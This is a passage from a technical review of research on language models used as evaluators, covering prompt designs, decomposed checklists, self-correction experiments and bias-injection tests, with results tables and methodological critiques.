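| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.683 | 0.659 | 0.690 | 0.536 | 0.537 | 0.562 |
| Command R+ | 0.597 | 0.555 | 0.636 | 0.505 | 0.462 | 0.521 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.665 | 0.691 | 0.700 | 0.520 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

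SEEval came first in all eight comparisons, by between 0.007 and 0.039. Analysing each item before rating it beat G-Eval in five comparisons (once by 0.001) and lost in three. Chiang and Lee had advised always asking for an explanation or analysis, but for some later models, following that advice lowers agreement with people.

SEEval's lead also depends on running each prompt only once. When Wu and colleagues took 20 samples per item from Claude 3 Sonnet, SEEval scored 0.528 on SummEval and analysing first scored 0.530. They describe SEEval as 20 times more efficient, but the saving comes from replacing 20 runs with one. A single run of G-Eval over Topical-Chat took 1,467 seconds, slightly less than SEEval's 1,607. Wu and colleagues propose that explaining the task lets the model recast it in familiar terms and break a subjective quality into more objective parts. The second would be a form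 of decomposition, but the experiment only compares final scores with human ratings, so it doesn't show whether either mechanism is at work.

The largest test of evaluation prompts is Liu, Shi and colleagues' *REIFE* (2025), which tries each of 15 prompting methods on 25 open-weight models. The evaluator reads an instruction and two answers, then picks the answer that follows the instruction better. It judges 1,030 pairs of answers from four human-labelled datasets. It sees each pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average over the two orders, with 50% expected from guessing.

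Across all models and datasets, a direct verdict was right 66.2% of the time. Asking for reasoning first lowered that to 65.6%, a small but statistically significant drop. Taking a majority vote over nine sampled verdicts with reasoning brought accuracy back to 66.2%. The drop may not apply to strong models. On the easiest of the four datasets, the highest accuracy from any model was 94% with a direct verdict and 96% with reasoning, and on the other three the best results differed by less than half a percentage point.

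Reasoning didn't reliably help on a more subjective task either. In *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs*, Elaraby and Litman (2025) had models score 17,509 short notes that students wrote after class, from 1 (vague) to 4 (specific). The paper calls these notes reflections, a use of the word unrelated to model self-reflection. It measured agreement with human scores using a weighted Cohen's kappa, which penalises larger differences more. Without scored examples in the prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model reached 0.595 when it gave only a score and 0.556 when the prompt added "Think critically, consider all aspects, and then decide." In seven settings with scored examples, reasoning helped in three, hurt in three and made no difference in one. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on scored notes, reached 0.658, higher than any prompt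 they tried.

The instruction to "consider all aspects" doesn't name any aspects, so its weak results don't show whether a list of specific questions would work better.

### How decomposed evaluators build and combine their questions

Branch-Solve-Merge, which Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*, compares two chatbot answers in three stages:

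1. In the branch stage, the model reads the user's question, without the answers, and writes a list of criteria with a short description of each. For a request to write about a trip to Hawaii, these included relevance and clarity. For a coding question they included the correctness and readability of the code.
2. In the solve stage, the model takes one criterion at a time, compares the two answers on it, and gives each a score, for example from 1 to 5, with an explanation.
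3. In the merge stage, ordinary code adds up the scores, or another model call reads all the scores and explanations and decides the winner.

The method runs the solve stage again with the answers in the opposite order and records a tie if the two outcomes differ. With five criteria, this takes ten solve calls, plus the calls for branching and merging.

Saha, Levy and colleagues tested Branch-Solve-Merge on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of two-part questions. With LLaMA-2-70B-chat, agreement with human judges rose by up to 26 percentage points over a direct verdict or a majority vote among several reasoned verdicts, and position bias fell by up to 50 points. With GPT-4, which was already a better judge, agreement rose by 3 points. The "up to" figures are the best cases, and the typical gain may be quite different. All the reported measures concern the final choice between two answers,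 so they don't show how often the branch stage missed an important criterion or a solve call scored one wrongly.

Checklist methods replace the scores for each criterion with yes/no answers. CheckEval (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) splits a broad quality such as coherence into narrower aspects, turns these into yes/no questions, and derives the score from the answers. Every text judged on that quality gets the same questions. TICK (Cook and colleagues, 2024) instead generates a new checklist for each instruction. For "write a 50-word apology to a customer in French", the checklist would cover whether the text is in French, is about 50 words long and apologises. The score is the proportion of questions answered "yes".

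Zhou and Tan, whose software library includes ten published configurations of this kind, point out further differences. Some methods use a model answer to write the questions, some weight the questions, and some remove or rewrite poor ones. Two papers that report results for "a checklist" may therefore have tested quite different evaluators.

Lee, Kim and colleagues designed CheckEval because different models gave the same text very different ratings. They tested it with 12 evaluator models and report that average agreement among the models rose by 0.45. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, but they also report a strong correlation with human judgments. Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024) present a separate method with a nearly identical name, *Check-Eval*, in which a model writes a checklist and then applies it. They report higher correlations with human judgments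 than G-Eval.

Neither result shows how much the sub-questions themselves contributed. In G-Eval, the model gives a score with no explanation, the output format that did worst in Chiang and Lee's test. A checklist could therefore beat G-Eval without beating a single question that lets the model explain its score. CheckEval changes both the number of questions and the answer format, replacing one rating on a scale with several yes/no answers. Lee, Kim and colleagues blame the inconsistent ratings on both vague criteria and the use of a scale.

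The number of possible labels can matter even without sub-questions. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade students' short answers to science questions. It matched the expert labels 76% of the time with two labels, correct and incorrect, but 57% of the time with five, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant". Chance agreement is lower with more labels, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. Some of the benefit of a checklist might therefore come from just asking for a yes or no. A researcher could test this by comparing a ten-question checklist with one overall yes/no question.

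### When a list of aspects does worse than one question

*REIFE* comes closest to that comparison, because it tests a direct verdict against several kinds of decomposition on the same pairs of answers. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, averaged over the 25 models:

| Prompt | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 74.7 | 53.5 | 70.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 |
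| Free reasoning first | 73.6 | 53.6 | 70.2 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Questions written for the instruction | 75.8 | 56.2 | 70.7 | 65.7 | 67.1 |
| Aspects judged in separate calls | 77.1 | 42.3 | 72.5 | 62.3 | 63.6 |
| Aspects judged in one call | 69.6 | 40.8 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 60.8 |

Liu, Shi and colleagues modeled the two aspect prompts on Branch-Solve-Merge and similar methods. Decomposition with a separate call for each aspect gave the best results of all 15 methods on LLMBar-Natural and on MT-Bench, the set on which Branch-Solve-Merge had first done well. On LLMBar-Adversarial it lowered scores by 11 points, to below the 50% expected from guessing. Stronger models were affected too. The best score any model reached on that set fell from 83.1% with a direct verdict to 73.0% with aspects in separate calls.

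The adversarial set pairs an answer that follows the instruction with one that doesn't but looks better on the surface. In one example from *REIFE*, the instruction asks for the most common word in a sentence in which "from", "a" and "perspective" each appear twice. One answer lists those three words. The other claims, in a complete sentence, that the most common word is "humans" and that it appears twice, but it appears only once. The paper's overview of the aspect prompt lists accuracy, diversity, fluency and safety. Accuracy is therefore one of four considerations, and the false answer could easily win on fluency and tie on safety.

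The refund example shows how this happens when scores are added up. Suppose an evaluator compares the long, wrong reply with the curt, correct "14 days from delivery" and scores each aspect from 1 to 5:

| Aspect | Long reply, wrong period | Curt reply, right period |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Clarity | 4 | 4 |
| Tone | 5 | 2 |
| Practical detail | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 13 |

Every score in the table is reasonable, but the wrong reply still wins. As with the unweighted checklist, the error lies in how the evaluator combined the findings, so reviewing each finding would not help. The breadth-and-depth argument does not cover this kind of error, because its simple form depends on the evaluator acting on the flaw once it finds it.

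Questions tailored to the instruction avoid some of the problem. In the method on the third row of the table, the model first proposes up to three important questions about what a good answer needs. For the most-common-word task, one question was whether there can be more than one most common word, which is what the false answer gets wrong. This method raised the mean by 0.9 points and the adversarial score by 2.7. The evaluator uses the questions to guide a single verdict rather than answering each one and combining the results, so this isn't full decomposition. Also giving the model its own answer to the instruction for comparison raised the mean to 67.6%.

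The prompt with the highest mean, 67.9%, divides the work by answer instead of by criterion, analysing each of the two answers separately before comparing them. It raised the score by 8.3 points on the adversarial set but lowered it by 2.2 on InstruSum, where the task is to summarise an article to fit detailed requirements. The gain came mainly from weaker models, and the prompt ranked seventh when each method was paired with the models that suited it best.

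In the table, judging all aspects in one call was 2.8 points worse on average than giving each its own call, and 7.5 points worse on LLMBar-Natural. This is consistent with a trade-off between breadth and depth within a fixed budget, where checking more aspects in one response means checking each less thoroughly. However, the experiment didn't record how much the models wrote about each aspect.

Liu, Shi and colleagues conclude that weaker models gain more from elaborate prompts. For each model, they took the best improvement that any method achieved over a direct verdict, and these improvements were larger where the direct verdict was less accurate. But they picked the best of 14 methods separately on each dataset, so some of the apparent gain would arise by luck, especially for models that perform close to chance. The averages over all models are safer evidence, and in them most of the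 complex methods do worse than the simple one. The models in *REIFE* also date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones might combine aspects more sensibly, but a stronger model would not improve a method that simply adds up the scores.

### Checks with one planted error

*Benchmarking Contextual Understanding for In-Car Conversational Systems* (Habicht, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than any of these experiments to showing which consideration an evaluator missed when it was wrong. Working with the carmaker BMW, the researchers wrote 100 restaurant requests. For each, they made one suitable recommendation and five faulty ones, each with a single error in location, opening hours, cuisine, cost or rating. The evaluator had to say whether each of the 600 recommendations met the request.

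Every prompt, including the simplest, contained the same five rules and the instruction that breaking any one of them makes a recommendation incorrect, so all the prompts covered the same range of checks. The chain-of-thought prompts added one, three or five worked examples that go through the rules in turn. Like Biskupski and Kleber's comparison, this one doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the examples. At least one example is also flawed, because Habicht and colleagues introduce it as a time error even though its reasoning marks every detail as correct.

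The table gives F1 scores for the nine models that were not specially trained in reasoning. The target label is a suitable recommendation, so an evaluator that accepts every recommendation scores 0.29.

| Model | No examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.309 | 0.524 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.464 | 0.272 | 0.389 | 0.521 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.634 | 0.632 |
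| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.938 | 0.925 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.899 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.928 | 0.945 | 0.921 | 0.929 |
| GPT-4o | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.957 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.940 | 0.918 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.975 | 0.970 | 0.985 | 0.970 |

A single worked example hurt the three weakest models in different ways. The published precision and recall imply that Llama-3.1 8B went from accepting about 364 of the 600 recommendations to about 488, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went from about 314 to about 47. Models in the middle of the table improved a lot with examples. The four strongest had little room to improve, and GPT-4.1 did worse with every number of examples tested than with none.

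The results by type of error are more relevant to the argument about breadth and depth. Models without reasoning training most often misjudged recommendations with errors in opening hours or cost, and the larger ones only those with errors in cost. Every prompt told the evaluator to check both, so these mistakes are failures of depth rather than breadth. They are the clearest support in these experiments for the premise that telling an evaluator to check a point doesn't ensure that it does so correctly. The evidence is indirect, because the evaluator's verdict is a single true or false. It could reject a restaurant with the wrong opening hours because it misread the rating, and that would count as a success.

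In one case, a driver asked for cheap ramen at 20:40, and the system suggested a restaurant that had closed at 20:00. The price and distance were right, and the evaluator accepted the suggestion. In another, a driver asked for a "top-tier" Greek restaurant and got a low-cost one. The evaluator accepted that too, on the grounds that "top-tier" need not mean expensive. Habicht and colleagues count this as an error, but many people would take the phrase to refer to quality. When a label is disputable, more thorough checking may not make the evaluator more likely to agree with it.

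### Early mistakes and faults counted twice

Both of those cases came from a method in which several models argue before they vote. In a third case, the arguing spread a mistake. A driver had asked for a "premium elite" restaurant and received one in the "high" price category. GPT-4 Turbo was too literal and rejected the match because the words differed, and its explanation persuaded Llama-3.1 405B and Mistral-Large to reject it as well.

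Elaraby and Litman tested on a larger scale whether a bad explanation leads to a wrong score. They took 400 student notes that Mistral had scored correctly, had GPT-4o rewrite each explanation to justify a wrong score, and gave the rewritten explanations back to Mistral, which then gave a wrong score in 93% of cases. They suggest that this reliance on the explanation may be part of the reason agreement dropped when the model reasoned first.

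The figure probably overstates how far an ordinary reasoning error would spread. In the printed example, the rewritten explanation ends with the conclusion that the note deserves a score of 4, so the model could have copied the number without following the argument. A stricter test would put a mistake in the middle of the reasoning, such as a misreading of what the student wrote, and leave out the conclusion. The result does show that this model seldom went against the explanation it was given, even though it could see the student's note and had scored it correctly before.

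Decomposition may also count the same fault more than once. The wrong refund period could lower a reply's scores for accuracy, helpfulness and following company policy, and a merge stage that adds up the scores would penalise it three times. None of the experiments described here measured this, though Habicht and colleagues' design would suit the purpose. A researcher could plant one error, ask for a separate score on each criterion, and count how many scores fall. Double counting can hide a problem in a test like *REIFE*'s, because it pushes the verdict towards the correct one whenever the repeated fault is the one that matters.

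## Experiments on models reviewing their own answers

Researchers have studied self-reflection mainly in models that solve problems or write text, rather than in models that judge answers. The results are still relevant to evaluators because a verdict is also an answer, but how far they apply depends on what the model has to check during the review and what it is allowed to change.

### The 2023 dispute

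*Self-Refine* reported average gains of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, without training or outside feedback. Most of the tasks involved improving a text or a program. GPT-4's revised dialogue replies had a preference score of 74.6%, against 25.4% for its first drafts. On grade-school maths, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. For 94% of the maths solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so it rarely had anything to revise.

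Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested questions that each have one right answer. The model answered, reviewed its answer in a second call, and answered again in a third. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after one review:

| Model | Maths: first | Maths: reviewed | Multiple choice: first | Multiple choice: reviewed |
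|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 38.1 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 |

The two papers barely conflict on maths, where neither found a useful gain. On other tasks, they tested different things. Revision can nearly always improve the first draft of a dialogue reply, but a maths answer that is already correct has no room for improvement and could become wrong.

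Of these formats, multiple choice is the closest to an evaluator's verdict, and GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy on it. Huang and colleagues blame the wrong options, which often look relevant enough that a model asked to reconsider may switch to one. The review prompt for GPT-3.5 also told it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. More neutral wording didn't prevent the drop. Across three such prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 84.0% to between 74.5% and 81.5% after one review.

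Some of the earlier gains came from the experimental design. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't make this requirement clear, but in the feedback prompt the model was asked which concepts were missing. ChatGPT's coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without review, and adding the *Self-Refine* review lowered it to 75.1%. A study of evaluators could make the same mistake by mentioning the refund period only in the review prompt, in which case the second verdict might be better just because the model had received a better prompt.

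Other studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, reviewing an answer only if it was wrong, which makes the damage rate zero by design. GPT-3.5's multiple-choice accuracy rose to 89.7% under that rule but fell to 38.1% without it. The rule would be even worse for a two-label verdict, because telling an evaluator that "acceptable" is wrong gives it the right answer.

### Correction and damage rates in later models

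In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones under two review methods. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), the model writes questions that test its draft, answers them without outside evidence, and revises. In RARR, the model looks up external sources before revising. With CoVe, it corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. With RARR, it corrected 47.1% and spoiled 4.5%. If c is the correction rate and m is the rate of spoiling right answers, review stops helping once the accuracy of the first answers reaches the break-even point c/(c + m), which is about 84% for CoVe and 91% for RARR.

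The rates also varied by task. Combining them with Claude's first accuracy on each task gives the change that a review should produce:

| Task | First accuracy | CoVe: break-even | CoVe: implied change | RARR: break-even | RARR: implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science) | 32.3% | 80% | +18.8 points | 85% | +19.0 points |
| AQUA (maths) | 81.3% | 82% | +0.2 points | 92% | +5.7 points |
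| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 88.3% | 89% | +0.2 points | 92% | +2.0 points |

Where Claude was already accurate, almost all of the benefit required outside evidence. These figures are approximate because the reviewed answers came from several models, so Claude may often have been reviewing another model's work.

Tie and colleagues also compared CoVe with RCI, the free-form review that Huang and colleagues had tested. Averaged over several models, CoVe scored 2 to 17 points higher on each of the seven tasks. This is some support for combining sub-questions with self-reflection, since CoVe gives the review specific questions to answer. *Self-Refine* had similarly found that specific feedback led to better revisions than generic feedback on all three tasks where it compared them. However, most of CoVe's gain on easier problems may come from reasoning alone. On grade-school maths, CoVe raised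 accuracy by 5.8 points over a direct answer, and ordinary chain-of-thought raised it by 5.5.

A newer set of experiments, by Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, shows how widely the rates differ between tasks. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check, because the model only has to substitute them into the formula. The other two tasks in the table are multiple-choice sets, a reasoning test called BBEH and an expert-level test called Humanity's Last Exam. Each cell gives the correction rate and then the damage rate, calculated from the published counts:

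| Model | Logical formulas | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% / 6% | 12% / 35% | 10% / 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% / 0% | 20% / 38% | 12% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% / 0.5% | 11% / 8% | 17% / 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% / 0.7% | 27% / 23% | 19% / 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 100% / 0% | 25% / 3% | 16% / 27% |

When Claude Haiku reviewed its answers on Humanity's Last Exam, it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It had so few right answers to lose that correcting even a small share of its wrong ones outweighed the losses. An evaluator that started at 80% accuracy and changed answers at the same rates would end up below 25%. A rise in accuracy on a very hard test is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

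Stronger models have fewer errors to correct, and those errors may also be harder to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models the same 500 maths problems and had each review only its wrong answers. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 29.1%, while DeepSeek, which got 94% of the problems right, corrected 16.7%. Li suggests that weaker models make more arithmetic slips, which are easy to catch on review, while stronger models more often misread the problem. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, too few to establish a difference. If DeepSeek had also reviewed its 470 correct answers, spoiling more than five of them, about 1%, would have lowered its overall accuracy.

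Finding an error and fixing it were also separate abilities. GPT-3.5 labelled 81.5% of its wrong solutions incorrect, three times as many as it fixed. Claude labelled only 10.1% incorrect but fixed 29.1%, apparently by solving the problem again without recognising the mistake. GPT-3.5's figure may overstate its ability to detect errors, because Li showed the models only wrong solutions, and a model that called everything incorrect would have scored 100%.

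### Outputs with many requirements

The closest evidence on how well evaluators with long checklists would review their many findings comes from models that write text to meet several requirements at once. In *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), models reasoned and answered, then reviewed both the reasoning and the answer in a second call. On IFEval, whose prompts have one to three simple constraints such as a minimum word count, the review improved the results of 11 of 14 models. On ComplexBench, which combines several constraints and makes some depend on others, the review worsened the results of 10 of 14.

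These changes are measured against the first answer with reasoning, and reasoning had already lowered most scores. Compared with answering directly, reasoning plus review helped only about half the models on IFEval and hurt at least ten on ComplexBench. DeepSeek-V3, for example, met 71.2% of the ComplexBench constraints when it answered directly, 71.1% after reasoning, and 65.2% after reasoning and review.

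The base-rate effect can't explain why the two tests differ. DeepSeek-V3 started lower on ComplexBench than on IFEval, so it had more errors to correct and fewer successes to spoil. On ComplexBench, its review must have corrected a smaller share of the failures, spoiled a larger share of the successes, or both. One likely reason is that rewriting a text to satisfy one constraint can break another. *Self-Refine* found that revising an acronym could improve one quality and make another worse. ComplexBench's scoring amplifies such damage, because failing one constraint automatically fails every constraint that depends on it.

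An evaluator can avoid some of this if the review handles each answer separately and ordinary code combines them. Changing the answer about the refund period then doesn't require changing the answer about politeness. A review that rewrites the whole assessment is closer to the ComplexBench task. Li and colleagues did not test either kind of evaluator, and ComplexBench differs from IFEval in more than the number of constraints. The result is therefore a reason to test long checklists separately, but it isn't evidence that reviewing them fails.

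### Whether models overlook errors in their own text

A model might fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it, or because it tends to carry on from what it has already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contains the error, such as "The answer is 3" after the question 1 + 1. In the other, the error is at the start of the model's own response and the model continues from there. The blind spot is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error moves from the user's text to the model's:

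blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in its own text / accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models that were not trained to reason was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so in most of these cases the models could correct the error but had not started to.

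Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, which limits how much relabeling errors could improve detection.

When a model reviews its own verdict, developers can present that verdict as the model's earlier turn or quote it in a new message as if another grader had written it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a similar change in *The Self-Correction Illusion*. They put a false claim in a model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. With the most effective label, the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the claim rose significantly in 10 of 12 model-task combinations, by 23 to 93 percentage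 points. Each combination had 30 items.

The repetition also draws attention to the false claim, which appeared only within the reasoning in the baseline version. In a further test on one model, Chen and colleagues attributed part of the gain to setting the claim apart in brackets or tags, and the rest to the role label. A real review can't mark the false claim this way because nobody knows in advance which claim is false. The relabelling also did not make final answers more accurate, since the models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In an evaluator, the same change might make the explanation more honest without changing the verdict.

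Both main results also come from text that contains an error, so they can't show whether "Wait" or a new label would lead an evaluator to reject more of its correct verdicts too.

### What repeated rounds add and cost

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Butler, Kozodoi et al., 2025), a study by Amazon and the retailer Zalando, compared zero, one and three rounds of reflection in seven models. The first round brought most of the gain. On 100 maths problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 74% to 86% after one round and 88% after three, while the small Amazon Nova Micro went from 22% to 71% after one and 72% after three. *Self-Refine* also found diminishing returns. Its code-optimisation score rose by 5.0 points in the first round and by 0.9 in each of the next two.

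The size of the maths gain probably comes from chain-of-thought prompting and has little to do with self-criticism. The first prompt asked only for an answer, while the reflection prompt began "Please reiterate your answer by thinking step by step" and never told the model to look for errors. A model that followed it would be using chain-of-thought for the first time. This would also explain why no model changed a right maths answer to a wrong one. Results were mixed for writing database queries, where the first prompt already required reasoning. Three rounds of reflection raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy by 5.6% in relative terms, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by about 4.8% after one.

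Each round costs more than the one before, because the model has to process the whole conversation again. Suppose the refund policy, the customer's question, the reply and the instructions take up 1,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), each assessment takes 200, and each request for a review takes 50:

| Procedure | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
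| One verdict and one review | 2 | 2,250 | 400 |
| One verdict and three reviews | 4 | 5,500 | 800 |
| Four independent verdicts | 4 | 4,000 | 800 |

Storing the parts of the conversation that the model has already processed makes later rounds cheaper. In a database example, Butler and colleagues cut the cost of three rounds by up to 28% this way, but saved little time.

The last row of the table matters because taking a majority vote among independent verdicts can also improve accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses each, debate reached 83.0% on grade-school maths and majority voting reached 88.2%. Butler and colleagues didn't include a majority vote, so their results don't show whether the extra rounds were a good use of the money.

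### From answers to verdicts

A high correction rate alone doesn't show that a review helps an evaluator with only two possible labels. Any change to a wrong verdict makes it right, whereas a wrong answer to a maths problem can become another wrong answer. Correction may therefore look easier for an evaluator, but any change to a right verdict also makes it wrong. If an evaluator with 80% accuracy changed 30% of its verdicts at random, it would correct 30% of its wrong verdicts but reverse 30% of its right ones, and its accuracy would fall to 62%.

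If CoVe's overall rates applied to verdicts, an evaluator with 77% accuracy, like the one in *PQR*, would gain about 3.6 points from a review. The refund evaluator that was right on 86 of 100 replies would lose about 0.7 points. But there is no strong reason to expect the same rates for verdicts, and only experiments that review verdicts can measure them. The next two sections cover those experiments.

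The task matters as much as the starting accuracy. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate how easily answers to each part of BBEH could be checked, and the more checkable parts gained more from review (a correlation of 0.65). Parts that needed no checking and little reasoning, such as recommending a film, gained little or got worse. This fits Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that review works better when the model has something to consult, such as the refund policy.

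Even for the refund period, a rejection is easier to check than an acceptance. If the evaluator rejects the reply and quotes the policy's line about electronics, a reviewer can confirm the verdict by reading that line. If it accepts the reply, no single line proves the verdict right, so the reviewer has to search the whole reply again for a flaw the first pass missed.

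## Bias tests of evaluators that reflect on their verdicts

Bias injection lets researchers test self-reflection on verdicts while knowing in advance what might mislead the evaluator. They take an item with a known right answer, add a cue irrelevant to quality, and see whether accuracy falls. In the refund case, they might put the line "90% of customers preferred this reply" next to the reply with the wrong refund period. An evaluator that accepts the reply only when the line is present shows bandwagon bias, a tendency to side with a reported majority. Researchers can then measure whether self-reflection restores the right verdict.

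There is some reason to expect better results here than in the general experiments on self-correction, where reviews often did harm. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* that a biased evaluator already has the knowledge to judge fairly but doesn't use it. If so, a review only has to make the model disregard the biasing cue, and doesn't need new evidence or better reasoning.

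### A general instruction to check for bias

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) added one instruction to the evaluator's system prompt, which precedes every item. They asked the model to reflect on its reasoning, check for bias, and adjust if it found any, without naming a particular bias. The study gives no correction or damage rates because the model judged and reflected in one response.

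The tests covered two reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1 was paired with DeepSeek-V3, and R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek trained to reason like R1, was paired with Llama 3.3 70B itself. GPT-4o was a fifth model with no counterpart. The reflection tests used two sets of 100 items, one from Truthy-DPO, which has pairs of answers that differ in factual accuracy, and one of chemistry questions with ten options each. The bandwagon bias test included a claim that most people preferred a wrong answer. The authority bias test attached a made-up citation or expert endorsement to the wrong answer.

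Averaged over the five models, reflection raised accuracy under bandwagon cues by 10 percentage points on Truthy-DPO and 8 on chemistry. Under authority cues it added 1 point and 16 points. On tests of position bias, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4. The bandwagon and authority figures are easier to interpret next to the accuracy that the same models reached with no cue at all:

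| Test | No cue | Cue | Cue and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, Truthy-DPO | 64% | 47% | 57% |
| Bandwagon, chemistry | 50% | 50% | 58% |
| Authority, Truthy-DPO | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Authority, chemistry | 55% | 39% | 55% |

Reflection helped most clearly in the authority test on chemistry, where the cue lowered the score by 16 points and reflection recovered all of them. On Truthy-DPO, the bandwagon cue lowered the score by 17 points, and reflection recovered 10. The authority cue lowered the Truthy-DPO score so little that there was almost nothing to recover.

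The bandwagon result on chemistry needs another explanation. The cue didn't lower average accuracy, but reflection still raised it by 8 points, and four of the five models did better with both the cue and reflection than with neither. The reflection prompt may have made the models reason more carefully about difficult questions, with or without a cue. Wang, Lou and colleagues didn't test the prompt on items without a cue, so their results don't show whether reflection reduced bias or raised accuracy in general.

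Run-to-run variation could also account for part of the 8-point gain. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on chemistry with no cue should be about the same throughout the study, but the published figure is 76% in the bandwagon test, 91% in the authority test and 95% in a test with irrelevant sentences. Each figure is an average of three runs. If the baseline can move by 19 points, an 8-point gain is weak evidence of a real effect.

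Wang, Lou and colleagues compared reflection with two other remedies. One was a system prompt that described the four biases they studied and told the model how to resist them. The other gave the model five worked examples for each bias, with an analysis of why the cue was irrelevant. Across the four tests in the table, the average gain was about 8 points with the descriptions, 9 with reflection and 14 with the examples. Reflection did about as well as the system prompt even though the reflection instruction never mentioned majorities or experts and the system prompt warned against both.

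### Whether reasoning models gain more from reflection

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reflection is particularly effective for reasoning models, which have had more practice at checking their own work. The matched pairs don't support this. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, when they added the reflection instruction:

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-70b (reasoning) | Llama 3.3 70B |
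|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, Truthy-DPO | +7 | 0 | +17 | +21 |
| Bandwagon, chemistry | +11 | +13 | +4 | +3 |
| Authority, Truthy-DPO | −2 | −5 | +2 | +13 |
| Authority, chemistry | +9 | +14 | +22 | +28 |
| Mean | +6.3 | +5.5 | +11.3 | +16.3 |

The reasoning model did better than its ordinary counterpart in three of the eight comparisons. The two reasoning models gained 8.8 points on average, and their counterparts gained 10.9. GPT-4o gained 2.3, so including it lowers the average for ordinary models to 8.0, slightly below the reasoning models. The conclusion then depends on a model that has no reasoning counterpart in the study.

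A fairer comparison might account for how many errors each model had left to fix. With the bandwagon cue on chemistry, reflection cut R1's error rate from 19% to 8%, removing more than half of its errors, while V3's rate fell from 53% to 40%, a reduction of about a quarter. Measured this way, R1 did better than V3 in all four tests. But R1-70b did at most slightly better than Llama on chemistry and clearly worse on Truthy-DPO. The claim therefore holds for R1 and V3 but not for R1-70b and Llama, and neither result is firm with only 100 items per test.

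### Phrases that only look like reflection

While studying position bias, Wang, Lou and colleagues noticed that the reasoning models tended to favour the later of two answers. On one set of human preferences, R1 was right 60% of the time when the better answer came first and 85% of the time when it came second. They suspected that this came from training on texts in which the conclusion follows the deliberation, which may lead a model to treat whatever comes later as more considered.

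In one test, researchers inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The phrase contains no information about either answer, but it shifted the DeepSeek models further towards the second answer. The researchers call this superficial reflection bias. It also affected DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. They suggest this may be because the DeepSeek models share some training data.

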